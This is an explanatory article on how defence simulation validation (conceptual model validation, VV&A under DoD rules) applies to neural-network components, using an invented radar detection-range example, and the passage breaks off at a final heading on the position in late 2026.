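# Conceptual Model Validation for Learned Components in Military Simulations

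## What conceptual model validation checks, and what a learned component lacks

In conceptual model validation, reviewers examine the ideas behind a simulation before anyone compares its outputs with real data. The conceptual model is a written description of what the simulation represents, including its assumptions, theories, structure, algorithms and limits. Armed forces use simulations to train crews, compare weapon designs and replace field tests that are too expensive or dangerous, so a mistaken assumption in a simulation can affect a purchase or a war plan.

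Conceptual model validation was developed for programs that people wrote by hand. Some simulations now include learned components, whose behavior comes from training on data or from trial and error. For example, a neural network might estimate how far away a radar will detect an aircraft. Training adjusts thousands to billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until its outputs match recorded cases. Whatever relation the network uses between aircraft and detection range is encoded in those weights. No engineer wrote that relation down, so it is missing from the conceptual model a reviewer receives.

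### Verification, validation and accreditation

Defense organizations assess whether to trust a simulation through verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A). *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001), a US Department of Defense (DoD) introduction, defines all three, and current US policy keeps the definitions almost word for word. Verification means checking that the program matches its conceptual description and specifications ("Did I build the thing right?"). Validation means determining how accurately the model and its data represent the real world for the model's intended use ("Did I build the right thing?"). Accreditation is the official decision that the simulation is acceptable for one specific purpose. *Model Verification and Validation Methods*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, describes accreditation as a management decision, not a technical process.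 The official in charge can accredit the simulation in full, limit its use, order changes, ask for more information or refuse.

A simulation's validity depends on its intended use, so one that is valid for one purpose may be worthless for another. DoD illustrates this with a simulated tank. In a command exercise that mixes simulated and live tanks, the simulated tank has to look so real that participants cannot tell the difference. In a study comparing possible purchases, its appearance hardly matters, but the losses it inflicts and suffers must be right.

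*An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) places validation at two points in development. Developers first write a conceptual model and reviewers validate it, repeating both steps until the model is satisfactory. Programmers then turn it into code, which reviewers verify. The last step, which Sargent calls operational validation and others call results validation, compares the simulation's output with the behavior of the real system. If that comparison forces a change to the code or the conceptual model, the checks start again.

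In practice the sequence is looser. Çilden, Sezer and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative and Incremental Validation of Simulation Conceptual Models*, advise against treating the steps as strictly sequential, because users, sponsors and engineers discover their own assumptions only as the work goes on. Drawing on experience at a Turkish defense contractor, they recommend short repeated cycles. Reviewers still examine the conceptual model under this approach, but at different times.

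### What reviewers look for

Sargent's definition of conceptual model validity has two parts with different standards. Reviewers must determine that the theories and assumptions underlying the model are correct, and that its representation of the real thing, its structure, its logic, and its mathematical and causal relationships are "reasonable" for the intended purpose.

Reviewers can test the first part fairly rigorously. Suppose a simulation of an air base assumes that damaged aircraft arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). Reviewers can check this against arrival records from a real base. If the model assumes that a system's next state depends only on its present state (the Markov property), they can check whether that is true of the real system. The second part requires judgment. A model that treats a tank company as a single unit may be reasonable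 for a theater-wide campaign but much too coarse for a street fight.

Sargent names two main techniques for these evaluations. In face validation, experts on the real system examine the conceptual model, usually as a flowchart or a set of equations, and judge whether it is correct and reasonable for its purpose. In a trace, reviewers follow one entity through each part of the model and then through the whole. For example, they might follow an aircraft from detection to tracking to the decision to fire, checking at each step that the logic is correct and the model is still accurate enough. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) adds a third technique, the structured walkthrough, in which the developer explains the model in detail to a group of peers, and all three techniques require something a person can read.

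*Ideas About Simulation Conceptual Model Development* (Pace, 2000), written at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes what a conceptual model should contain. For Pace, the model starts with context, meaning authoritative information about the subject, such as the laws of physics or military doctrine. It then describes the simulation's elements, including the assumptions, algorithms, data and relationships for each. A developer might treat a radar as one element or split it into antenna and receiver, and the model should record that choice. Pace suggests documenting nine items. Several are administrative, such as a point of contact and a development plan, but the list also includes the general assumptions, the possible states and behaviors of whatever the developer is describing, and the algorithms.

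Pace says the resulting conceptual model should be complete, consistent in such things as units and levels of detail, coherent, and correct for the application. Coherence means that every element has a function and every part can be activated. Pace allows approximations where computation requires them, provided the developer states the reason.

Pace wrote that no generally accepted guidelines existed for deciding which attributes of a subject to represent, or how faithfully, and saw little consensus on how to evaluate a finished conceptual model. Building one was "still an art". Yet Pace also called the conceptual model the "only rational basis" for judging what a simulation can do in circumstances that nobody has specifically tested. A test result covers only the conditions of the test. Applying it to other conditions requires a reason to think the same relation still holds there, and the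 written model should contain that reason.

### What remains on paper when a component is learned

In a parenthetical remark in a 2015 tutorial, Sargent distinguishes simulation models from empirical ones. Simulation models are structural, meaning that they contain logical and causal relationships that occur in the real system. Empirical models, such as regressions, are developed purely from data. Sargent's whole procedure is for structural models. A neural network fitted to radar records is an empirical model, even inside an otherwise structural simulation.

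A learned component's developers still normally document a fair amount, and each item rests on assumptions that a reviewer can challenge.

The choice of inputs limits what the network can respond to. If humidity is not an input, the network can respond to it only through another input that happens to vary with it. The choice of outputs also carries an assumption. Returning a single detection range assumes that one number is enough, though a probability of detection at each distance might serve the user better. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's layers and connections, restricts what relations it can express. The training objective, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, determines how much each error counts. With average squared error, an overestimate of 10 km counts as much as an underestimate of 10 km, though a defender may care far more about one than the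 other. Common kinds of target also count more than rare ones. Finally, the developers choose which radars, weather and targets the data covers, and which data to discard.

A learned component lacks a description of the relation between its inputs and outputs that an expert can read and compare with theory. It also lacks a statement of its limits. A textbook formula comes with conditions under which it holds, and the developer can copy them into the conceptual model. A network returns a number for any input of the right format, and the number does not show whether the input resembled the training data.

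As a result, face validation and traces have no conceptual model to examine in the learned component. An expert can look at the architecture diagram, but the same diagram would describe a network trained on sonar. A reviewer can trace an aircraft through the simulation normally until it reaches the learned component, where the trace shows long lists of unlabeled intermediate values. Verification is also more limited, because programmers can confirm that the code multiplies the right matrices but have no specification of the function the matrices were supposed to compute.

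Çilden and colleagues describe validation as the process in which people gradually make their tacit assumptions explicit by arguing with one another. This works because people hold those assumptions. When a network learns an assumption from its data, there may be nobody who holds it and could raise it in a meeting.

### A constructed example: radar detection range

The following case is invented, with round numbers, to show the difference on a relation that engineers know well. The radar range equation gives the greatest distance R at which a radar can detect a target:

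R = [P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ S)]^(1/4)

Here P is the transmitter's power, G measures how strongly the antenna concentrates energy in one direction, λ is the wavelength, and S is the weakest echo the receiver can detect. σ is the target's radar cross-section, which expresses in square metres how large the target appears to the radar. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target and weakens with the square of the distance. The echo does the same on its way back, so the returning power falls with the fourth power of distance, which is why the equation has a fourth root.

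Fix the radar and let only the target vary. If the radar detects a target of 1 square metre at 100 km, it detects one of 10 square metres at 178 km and one of 0.0625 square metres at 50 km. (The last figure is easy to check: 0.0625 is one sixteenth, and the fourth root of one sixteenth is one half.)

Suppose a developer has records only for targets between 1 and 10 square metres and trains a component on them. Training happens to produce a logarithmic curve through the two end points, R = 100 + 77.8 log₁₀ σ.

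| Cross-section (m²) | Range equation (km) | Logarithmic curve (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 178 | 178 |
| 3 | 132 | 137 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 71 | 53 |
| 0.0625 | 50 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 32 | −56 |

Between 1 and 10 square metres, the curve stays within about 4 percent of the true relation. If the user asked for 5 percent accuracy, the curve would pass results validation on data from that interval. Somebody might then use the simulation to study an attack by small missiles. Against a missile of 0.0625 square metres flying at 250 metres per second, the range equation gives the defenders 200 seconds of warning, but the curve gives them only 25. Because of a curve that nobody chose, the study would conclude that the defense is hopeless or that the missile is exceptional.

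A reviewer with the range equation on paper can see the fourth root and knows where it comes from. The reviewer can also see that the equation has no term for the height of the antenna or the target, so it doesn't account for the horizon. With an antenna 20 metres up and a missile 10 metres above the sea, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 31 km away, so even the 50 km figure is wrong for that use. The equation also has no term for jamming or for echoes from waves. An expert can find these gaps in a few minutes without running anything.

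The same expert would also reject the logarithmic curve in a few minutes if it were written down. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so below about 0.05 square metres the curve gives an impossible negative detection range. The user is protected because the expert can read the relation, whether it is right or wrong. In a network with one input, two layers of 64 units and one output, the same curve is encoded in 4,353 weights, and no single weight represents the exponent or the mistake.

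With a single input, a reviewer should run the network on small cross-sections and plot the result. Real components take more inputs. Ten inputs tried at ten values each make ten billion combinations, which a computer doing a million runs a second finishes in under three hours. Twenty inputs would take it about three million years. The runs would also show only what the network outputs, so somebody would still have to know the right answers.

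### The same pattern in real systems

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) is the classic demonstration that this happens outside made-up examples. It examines the training pipeline, which consists of the data, architecture, objective and training procedure. A pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, the examples developers set aside for testing, which are of the same kind as the training data. Standard practice treats such models as interchangeable.

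One illustration in the 2020 version uses a textbook epidemic model instead of a neural network. In the model, people catch the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so data from the first weeks determine only that difference. As an invented example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.3 with D = 5 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. The two fit the early data equally well, but at the peak the first has about 15 percent of the population infected at once and the second about 6 percent.

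So a written model can be underspecified too, but anyone who reads its equations can see that early data fix only β − 1/D, and can then measure D from patient records. A network also leaves quantities undetermined, but it doesn't label them, so a reader can't see what to measure.

In a direct experiment on networks, the group trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same code. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the data. On the standard test the fifty scored 75.9 percent on average with a spread of 0.11 points, so they looked nearly identical. On pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7 percent and the spread rose to 2.4 points, over twenty times as wide. The pipeline did not specify how the networks should treat pixelated images, so their treatment depended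 on the arbitrary choice of seed.

The medical cases are closer to a simulation reviewer's concerns. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plain-language account, reports that models for detecting eye disease varied from one random seed to another on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and by more than the standard tests would suggest. Models that predict acute kidney injury varied in how much they relied on the patient's physiology and how much on operational signals, which are traces of how the hospital runs. A conceptual model would have to state this dependence on hospital routine as an assumption, and a doctor reviewing it would reject that assumption.

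That research is several years old and ResNet-50 is small by present standards, but later studies have mostly found the problem to be broader. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that in 86 percent of medical imaging papers on classification, the claim to outperform a rival method had a more than 5 percent chance of being false. That estimate ignored the variation caused by random seeds. The paper's simulations, which it calls preliminary, indicate that including this variation raises the amount of evidence a claim needs.

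Two studies of language models found that the seed can matter on the ordinary test as well. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one training recipe, changing only the seed, and the scores moved roughly twice as much as the sampling error on a 1,000-question benchmark. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) initially found that a model improved steadily as its training set grew, by fourteen test items in 1,000, and one of the steps was statistically significant. When the model was retrained with three fresh seeds, the averages for the four training-set sizes differed by a single item. The usual confidence interval accounts for the choice of test items but not for variation between training runs.

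Sargent requires verification and validation to be repeated after any change to a model. Retraining a learned component during maintenance is such a change, even with the same data and code.

D'Amour and Heller recommended that developers write down what they require of a model beyond accuracy and then build stress tests for those requirements. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer models, lists the common forms: scoring subgroups separately, testing on data from a different source, and modifying an input in a specific way to look for inconsistent behavior. New technical fixes were still appearing in July 2026, such as *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026). Somebody has to think of each stress test, and the eye-disease team could do so because it knew that clinics buy new cameras. Reviewers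 who have a conceptual model can derive such tests from its list of assumptions, but without one they depend on experience and imagination.

### The case for testing results alone

There is a respectable argument that these requirements are too strict. It rests on a philosophy that Sargent's 2013 article calls positive economics, in which a model need only produce correct outcomes and its assumptions and internal structure don't matter. People who hold this view can point out that simulations have used lookup tables and regression fits for decades wherever theory was weak or slow to compute. They can also point to trace-driven simulation, an established method that Sargent describes, in which recordings from the real system drive the model in place of a theoretical distribution. On this view, a neural network is another way to fit data.

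The precedent is sound for components that a reviewer can inspect in full. A table of detection ranges with forty rows contains no theory, but a reviewer can read all forty, notice that the smallest target is 1 square metre, and ask what the program does for smaller ones. A regression with three coefficients is nearly as easy to inspect. A learned component small enough to plot in full deserves the same acceptance. A reviewer cannot see the limits of a network with twenty inputs in this way, so decades of experience with tables offer little guidance on whether to accept it.

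Many older simulations would probably also fail the review that a learned component cannot undergo. Pace reported "many horror stories" of simulations with no explicit conceptual model, a poor one, or incomplete documentation. Davis's RAND study for the Pentagon, *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, found a broad range of opinions and practices in the field. However, an engineer can still read the relations in an older simulation's source code. Reconstructing a conceptual model from that code is slow and expensive but ordinary work, whereas reconstructing one from a network's weights is a research problem. One candidate method is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces what the network does.

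The best support for relying on results validation comes from DoD's 2001 guide. It says newcomers often ask why they should spend money on verification first if validation shows that a simulation is accurate enough. "This is not a bad argument", the guide says, and it might be acceptable if testers could cover the full range of situations the simulation might meet, but they generally can't afford or manage to do so. The passage is about skipping verification, but the same reasoning applies to skipping review of the conceptual model. Where the range of use is narrow and testers can cover it densely, results validation may well be enough.

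Çilden and colleagues go further, arguing that it is not meaningful to discuss operational validity unless the parties have agreed on a conceptual model. That seems too strong. The logarithmic curve is accurate to about 4 percent between 1 and 10 square metres, and that statement is meaningful whether or not anyone knows the curve is logarithmic. But without a conceptual model, the user has no grounds for relying on the curve at 0.5 square metres.

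Military use makes it hard to stay within tested conditions. The systems of most interest often belong to an adversary or do not exist yet, and Sargent notes that very high confidence is usually impossible when nobody can collect data on the real system. DoD's guide gives the example of the Mark 14 torpedo, which American submarines carried at the start of their Second World War service. The Navy had not live-fired one since 1926, even though the torpedo got a new exploder in 1934, and had never fired one at the kinds of ship it was meant to sink. Three serious design flaws went uncorrected until the middle of the war. Good results for a whole simulation also do not establish the credibility of a component inside it. One of DoD's 1996 principles, reprinted in *The Doing of Verification and Validation* (2000), is that the credibility of the parts does not imply that of the whole, "and vice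 versa".

Somebody also has to decide which conditions count when judging whether a use is "inside tested conditions". In the radar example, the tested range looks obvious, from 1 to 10 square metres, because only cross-section varies. But real records might all come from one coast in summer, with one crew at the console. Whether a winter deployment falls inside the tested conditions then depends on whether the network learned something particular to summer, which nobody can tell from the summer results.

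## US defense accreditation rules applied to a learned component

Before the simulation goes into use in the US armed forces, an accreditation authority has to decide whether a winter deployment counts as a tested condition. The authority works mostly from plans, reports and lists of assumptions that the program has to supply.

Suppose a Navy program has to fill in the real US defense accreditation documents for a simulation of a ship defending itself against small missiles. The simulation contains a trained network that predicts radar detection range from twenty inputs, including the target's radar cross-section, its height and the humidity. The developers trained the network on tracking records from one coast in summer, and every target had a cross-section between 1 and 10 square metres.

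### The minimum record under Instruction 5000.61

The top-level rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Instruction 5000.61, 2024). It covers every model and simulation that supports a DoD decision, along with the associated data. Each needs verification and validation (V&V) throughout its life and accreditation for a specific intended use, with effort that matches the risk. The instruction does not mention machine learning, so the same requirements apply to the network as to any other model.

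Most of the minimum record is easy to fill in. The program gives dates and names, identifies the version, states the intended use, lists the acceptance criteria and describes what the reviewers did. Of these, only the version needs unusual care, because two training runs can produce different networks and the version number has to identify one particular file of weights.

The program must also list its data sources, with dates and descriptive information. For a simulation built on the range equation, the list covers only transmitter power, antenna gain, a receiver threshold and some target cross-sections. For the network, it includes every training record, and it matters more because those records replace the equation.

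The summary of results has to include the simulation's assumptions and limitations, and this is the first item the developers can't fully complete. They can list the assumptions they made themselves, such as the choice of inputs, but not the ones the network learned in training. If the best radar crew happened to be on duty in the most humid weeks, the network may have learned that humid air extends detection range, and the developers wouldn't know to list that assumption.

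Verification causes a different problem because reviewers need "the developer's conceptual description and specifications" to check the model against, and the developers have to decide what to submit as the description. If they submit the architecture and the training recipe, verification will confirm that they trained the network as planned but give the authority no information about radar. If they submit a performance target, such as 5 percent accuracy on test records, checking the network against it is results validation rather than verification. If they submit the range equation and declare the network a fast approximation to it, reviewers have a real conceptual model and can measure how far the network departs from it. This works well for networks that imitate a slower written model, but not for networks meant to capture something nobody could write down.

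The instruction also divides authority over validation in a way that suits written models better than learned ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on how a simulation represents foreign forces, and each military service does so for its own forces. They can review their parts of the range equation separately, because one symbol represents the missile's cross-section and several others represent the ship's radar. If the developers instead trained a network directly on the outcomes of past engagements, with the missile's type as a label, the same weights would represent both the missile and the radar, and neither organization could review its part separately.

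### Where the templates put conceptual model validation

The instruction recommends the templates in Military Standard 3022 (MIL-STD-3022) for the layout of the record. The current edition, NPFC's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (April 2012), was published before neural networks were common in engineering. DoD's separate rules for operational testing are stricter and require V&V plans to follow the standard.

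The four templates are an accreditation plan, a V&V plan, a V&V report and an accreditation report. *Advance M&S in Acquisition T&E* (Cortes, Wong et al., 2021), a study by the research organization MITRE, reproduces their outlines. All four share sections on the problem, the requirements and acceptance criteria, and the simulation's assumptions, capabilities, limitations and risks. Conceptual model validation does not appear in any main heading. It belongs in the fourth section of the two V&V documents. That section covers the planned methods in the V&V plan and the analysis of each completed task in the V&V report.

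DoD's *Recommended Practices Guide*, which lists "validate conceptual model" as an activity, describes what the task involves. As Cortes and colleagues summarize it, reviewers confirm that the conceptual model contains all the capabilities needed to meet the requirements. This is a weaker test than Sargent's, which requires the theories and assumptions to be correct. A conceptual model that reads "a trained network estimates detection range from twenty inputs" contains the required capability, so a lenient reviewer could approve it.

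The Navy's accreditation requirements are harder to satisfy. *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) describes the process at the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, which rates a simulation on ten characteristics. For full marks on one of these, conceptual model validation, the program must document the framework, algorithms, data sources and assumptions, and the conceptual model must describe the needs of the intended use "correctly and adequately". Another requires that the algorithms be valid and be used without violating their assumptions, which a reviewer can't confirm for a network whose assumptions are unknown.

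The table compares the main entries for a simulation that uses the range equation and one that uses the network.

| Entry | Range equation | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | A few measured parameters | Every training record, including what the developers discarded |
| Assumptions | Clear line of sight, no jamming, no echoes from waves | Inputs, outputs and training objective; blank for anything the network learned |
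| Limitations | Follow from the assumptions | Range of each recorded input; blank for conditions nobody recorded |
| Conceptual model validation | Expert checks the equation | Expert checks the design choices; blank for the relation between inputs and output |
| Implementation verification | Compare code with equation | Compare code with architecture; blank for the function the weights compute |
| Results validation | Compare with live data | Compare with live data kept out of training |

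One of the suggested appendices, the requirements traceability matrix, links each requirement to the part of the simulation that meets it. With written equations, the matrix links "account for target size" to the cross-section term and "account for rain" to an absorption term, but with the network it links both requirements to the same weights.

A blank does not by itself rule out accreditation. In the Navy process, it raises the risk rating, but the authority can still accept the risk or limit the approved use. Hall and Turner tie the amount of evidence needed to the consequences of a wrong answer, so a classroom trainer needs less than a simulation on which lives depend. The obvious limit here is to approve the network only for targets with cross-sections between 1 and 10 square metres. That is sensible, but such limits work only for conditions that somebody has identified, and other conditions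 are harder to identify than cross-section.

Documentation for conventional simulations also has gaps, though the developers can usually fill them in later. Cortes and colleagues examined the test plans of five acquisition programs and found that the documentation of simulations varied in organization and completeness. They also judged the guidance in the templates to be generic.

### A nine-step process without the step

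The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (May 2025) recommends a nine-step process from an Institute for Defense Analyses handbook. The program states the intended use, chooses which outputs to measure, identifies the factors that should affect them, sets acceptance criteria and estimates how much data it needs. It then alternates between testing and improving the model until the model is good enough. In step seven, it verifies that the final version "accurately represents the intended conceptual model". In step eight, it compares the model with real-world data, and in step nine, it decides whether the result is acceptable.

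No step validates the conceptual model. Step seven checks only whether the program matches that model. Step three comes closest, because experts have to list what should influence detection range, and one of them might mention the season or the crew. But the list is used to design the tests, and nobody has to compare it with what the simulation contains.

The omission is not good evidence of a decision to drop the check, because the guidebook is mainly about statistics, prescribes nothing, and refers programs to Instruction 5000.61 and MIL-STD-3022 for the formal requirements. The omission was still avoidable, since Cortes and colleagues had proposed their own nine objectives for simulations in test programs four years earlier, and the second was to validate the conceptual model.

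For a written simulation, the omission may do little harm, because somebody has to read the conceptual model to carry out step seven, and an expert who reads a bad assumption is likely to object. With the network, the expert has nothing about radar to read in step seven, so the assessment has to rely almost entirely on step eight.

### Keeping training data out of validation

How much one can rely on step eight depends on the data. The Department of Defense's strictest rules on this are in Manual 5000.102 (2024), which deals with accrediting simulations for use in operational testing. They apply when simulation results replace live data in operational tests, which examine whether a system works in realistic use, or in live-fire tests, which examine how well it survives attack or destroys its target. The manual would cover the ship-defense study if the Navy used it in place of missile firings.

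The manual forbids validating a simulation with data used to "create, fit, or train it". The rule applies to written models too, but it matters far more for networks. If engineers adjust one constant in the range equation to fit 400 records, the equation can match all 400 only if its form is roughly right. A network with several thousand weights can match every record, including the measurement errors, and still fail to predict the next flight.

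A learned component can comply with this rule if its developers plan for it. They first have to account for a difference in terminology. In machine learning, "validation data" usually means records that guide the training, for instance by showing when to stop. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers usually set aside 10 to 30 percent of the records as test data, use the rest for training and validation, and often train one last time on all of those remaining records. Only the test data can then be used for validation in the defense sense. If the developers compare fifty networks on the test data and keep the best one, the test data have helped to create the network and arguably no longer qualify either.

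Live data are expensive, so following the rule leaves less for training. Suppose the program can afford 60 flights past the ship and reserves 20 of them for validation. Even if the network is within tolerance on all 20, it could still be out of tolerance on up to 14 percent of such flights (at 95 percent confidence). Using all 60 flights for validation would lower that limit to 5 percent, but would leave the developers none for training.

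The manual also tells programs to feed live results back into the simulation in a repeated cycle of prediction, testing and refinement. Once the developers retrain the network on the 20 reserved flights, those flights can no longer validate it, and the next round needs new ones. A written model goes through the same cycle, but its engineers may need only a few flights to correct a drag coefficient.

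The rule's larger weakness is that it requires separate records but not separate conditions. The developers could comply fully by setting aside a random fifth of their summer records. Those records would come from the same coast and crews as the rest, and perhaps from the same flights, a few seconds apart. The network could then pass by relying on the coincidental humidity pattern, which the reserved records would also contain.

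Other parts of Manual 5000.102 partly cover this gap. The V&V plan must state how much of the intended range of conditions the live data cover. It must also describe any condition that the tests will not vary, or that the simulation leaves out, if it could significantly affect the results. A careful reviewer would ask about winter here, but someone still has to think of a condition before it can be listed, which is easier with an equation that has a term for it.

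Finally, the program has to know what the training data were. If it trained the network itself, it only needs to have kept records, but if it bought the network or built on a vendor's existing model, it may be unable to show that the validation flights were not in the training set. DoD warns in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that ordinary contracts may not give the government access to training data, and that testers sometimes can't run the trained model by itself. Programs therefore need to address the rule when they write the contract.

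### Validating the simulation part by part

When live data are scarce, Manual 5000.102 suggests structural validation, which means breaking a model into parts and validating each part and all the connections between them. Laboratory tests may be enough to validate a part even when they would not be enough for the whole model.

Hall and Turner compared a simulated missile flight with a real one. The two missiles flew very different paths, but both homed on the target and missed, and the simulated miss distance was half the measured one. Nobody could tell from the end result alone whether the simulation was any good.

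The analysts compared sideways accelerations and found that errors in the simulated autopilot contributed to the difference between the simulated and real flights. They also found that the real missile's instruments gave implausibly noisy readings between two and five seconds into the flight, so the simulation was more believable than the test for that period. When they fed the real flight's recorded guidance commands into the simulation, the simulated missile still flew too low, which pointed to its thrust or drag. These checks narrowed the search to parts of the simulation that an engineer could correct.

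This method worked because the simulation's parts corresponded to parts of a missile, and instruments can measure the quantities passing between them. If developers replaced only the autopilot with a network, the method would still work, because the network's inputs and commands would be measurable and engineers could test it on a bench. If they replaced the whole flight with one network that takes launch conditions and returns a miss distance, there would be no guidance command to compare with the recorded one and no place to insert the recorded one. Engineers could not check the network's layers instead, because nobody has laboratory measurements of what each layer should contain.

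A learned component can therefore be one of the parts in a structural validation, but reviewers usually can't divide it further into parts they can check. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep such components small and to choose inputs and outputs that instruments can measure. For the ship-defense study, a network that predicts how much signal the air absorbs would be much easier to validate than one that predicts detection range directly.

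The connections between a learned component and the rest of a simulation also need attention, because adding the component to an accredited simulation can reopen questions about parts that nobody changed. According to DoD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, simulations already accredited to drive conventional software need more testing before they drive machine learning. Networks can react to fine detail in their inputs that people and ordinary programs ignore. For example, a simulated sea surface might be slightly too regular, and a network could treat that regularity as information even though a human operator would not notice it.

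### Extrapolating beyond the live data

Testing on large targets, however extensive, provides no live data on small ones. Manual 5000.102 allows a program to extend results to an area that lacks live data by using physical law or other well-established knowledge, provided the program understands the limitations and quantifies the uncertainty.

Engineers can routinely use the fourth-root law in the radar range equation to convert a live result for a large target into a prediction for a small missile. They can also calculate how input errors affect the prediction. If they underestimate the missile's radar cross-section by 20 percent, the predicted range is about 5 percent too low.

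The same permission would extend to the network only if the program showed that the network, like real radars, follows the range equation. Part of this can be shown without new live data. Under the range equation, a 1 percent increase in cross-section raises detection range by about 0.25 percent, whatever the size of the target. On the logarithmic curve from the constructed example, the same increase raises it by 0.34 percent at 1 square metre and 0.19 percent at 10. A reviewer can therefore use the response test to find an error inside the tested interval that the accuracy test doesn't reveal.

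A network can pass such a test by following the law between 1 and 10 square metres and still depart from it at 0.5. The reviewer can also run the network at 0.5 and compare the output with the law. But confidence in that output then comes from the law, and the program might do better to use the law there directly.

The manual lists other options for areas without live data: mapping the simulation's behavior across all conditions, sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see how the outputs change), comparison with a more detailed model, and expert review. All four can be used on a learned component, because they only require running it. Comparison with a more detailed model is probably the most useful, since it supplies correct answers. Hall and Turner checked their simulation of infrared absorption in the air against MODTRAN, an industry-standard model. The results were similar, but experts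 had to explain the differences. Hall and Turner note that a program may have good reasons, such as cost or speed, not to use the better model all the time. Those are also common reasons for training a network.

A learned component weakens expert review more than any other part of accreditation. In the Navy process, experts judge the test data, the comparisons, an extensive sensitivity analysis and whether the assumptions are acceptable. For a neural network, they can judge all of these except the assumptions. Yet the May 2025 guidebook relies on experts to judge whether a model extends to conditions where live data are impossible to collect.

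If none of this is convincing, the manual says that the lack of live data may prevent accreditation for those conditions. A footnote in DoD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives a related warning. Statistical methods exist for validating a simulation when live data cover only a small part of its range, but they can't validate it across regions where live data are absent and the system's behavior "may be highly nonlinear", meaning that the output may bend or jump between one condition and the next.

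The footnote concerns simulations used to test AI systems, but the reasoning also applies to simulations that contain them. If a response is smooth, measurements at 1 and 10 square metres give a good indication of the response at 5. The same guidebook advises testers not to expect smooth changes between test points from machine learning. A learned component's results are therefore somewhat suspect even between test points, and more suspect outside the tested range.

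### DoD's guidance on machine learning

That guidebook, from February 2025, is DoD's most direct guidance on accrediting machine learning. It mainly covers AI in equipment the forces will use, such as a target recognizer. But it interprets Instruction 5000.61 as requiring verification, validation and accreditation of trained models and the data behind them. A network inside a simulation falls under the instruction regardless of that interpretation.

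The instruction leaves procedures for trained models to the military services and other DoD components. The guidebook reports that, at the time of writing, none of them had published procedures or standards for complying, and no one had issued official guidance on how to meet the data requirements. In the meantime, the guidebook lists what reviewers should examine.

| Review | What reviewers should examine |
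|---|---|
| Data verification | Correct values and labels; suitable format and scaling; relevance; enough quantity and variety; no deliberate corruption; no unwanted bias |
| Data validation | Full coverage of the mission; representative statistics; labels for everything that matters to the mission; synthetic data equivalent to real data; secrecy, privacy and ownership |
| Data preparation | How developers collected, transformed and scaled the data; protection of privacy and avoidance of bias; how they filled gaps or added synthetic records; how they divided the data into training and test sets |
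| Trained model | Precautions against overfitting (fitting the noise in the training records); match between training objective and mission priorities; methods to make the model more robust or harder to attack |

The data reviews would help the ship-defense program a great deal. Reviewers who ask whether the data provide full coverage would immediately find that small targets are missing, and probably that winter data are missing too. A data card, a structured summary of where a dataset came from and what it contains, would give reviewers much of what they need to ask that question.

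The question about the training objective is also useful, and an expert can answer it without inspecting the network's weights. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards the developer only for catching attacks, training will penalize every miss, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. A reviewer can find this conceptual flaw by reading the training objective.

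However, no item in the table covers whether the relation that the network learned is correct. The guidebook also changes what verification means. Reviewers establish that a trained model performs its task reasonably well on records outside the training set, instead of comparing the model with a conceptual description. In validation, they then judge whether that performance is good enough for the mission. Both steps now assess results, which is practical when there is no conceptual description but leaves out the check that a description would make possible.

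DoD seems aware of the loss. The guidebook argues that a model can do well on a few test cases by luck, so users need assurance that it makes decisions "for the right reasons". The guidebook suggests several tools, including feature attribution, which scores how much each input influenced an output.

Two of the other tools let experts restore part of a conceptual model. One is metamorphic testing, a kind of response test in which testers only need to know how changing an input should affect the output, if at all. They don't need to know the right output for any case. An expert could require that detection range double when cross-section rises sixteenfold, and that it not depend on the recording equipment's serial number.

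Formal methods go further by proving that a property holds for every input in a given range. The guidebook cites Neurify, a program that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. That network is much smaller than a language model but larger than many components a simulation would need. For the radar network, developers might try to prove that the predicted range is never negative and never falls as the target grows. The logarithmic curve would satisfy the second property but not the first. The proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, so the experts still have to supply the knowledge. But a list of twenty such properties would be a partial conceptual model that people could read, dispute and check.

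The guidebook describes the theory of how trained models work as limited and says it has "yet to generate practical tools" for establishing where a model performs well. It also warns that developers can't generally predict how much retraining on new data will change a model's performance, which leaves the accreditation authority to judge which updates need a new review. These limits make some service rules a poor fit for learned components. The May 2025 guidebook notes that the Army can accredit a simulation for a whole class of applications, after which a new application within that class need not repeat the full V&V. A network that gives good ranges for one member of the class may not do so for the next.

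### The position in late 2026

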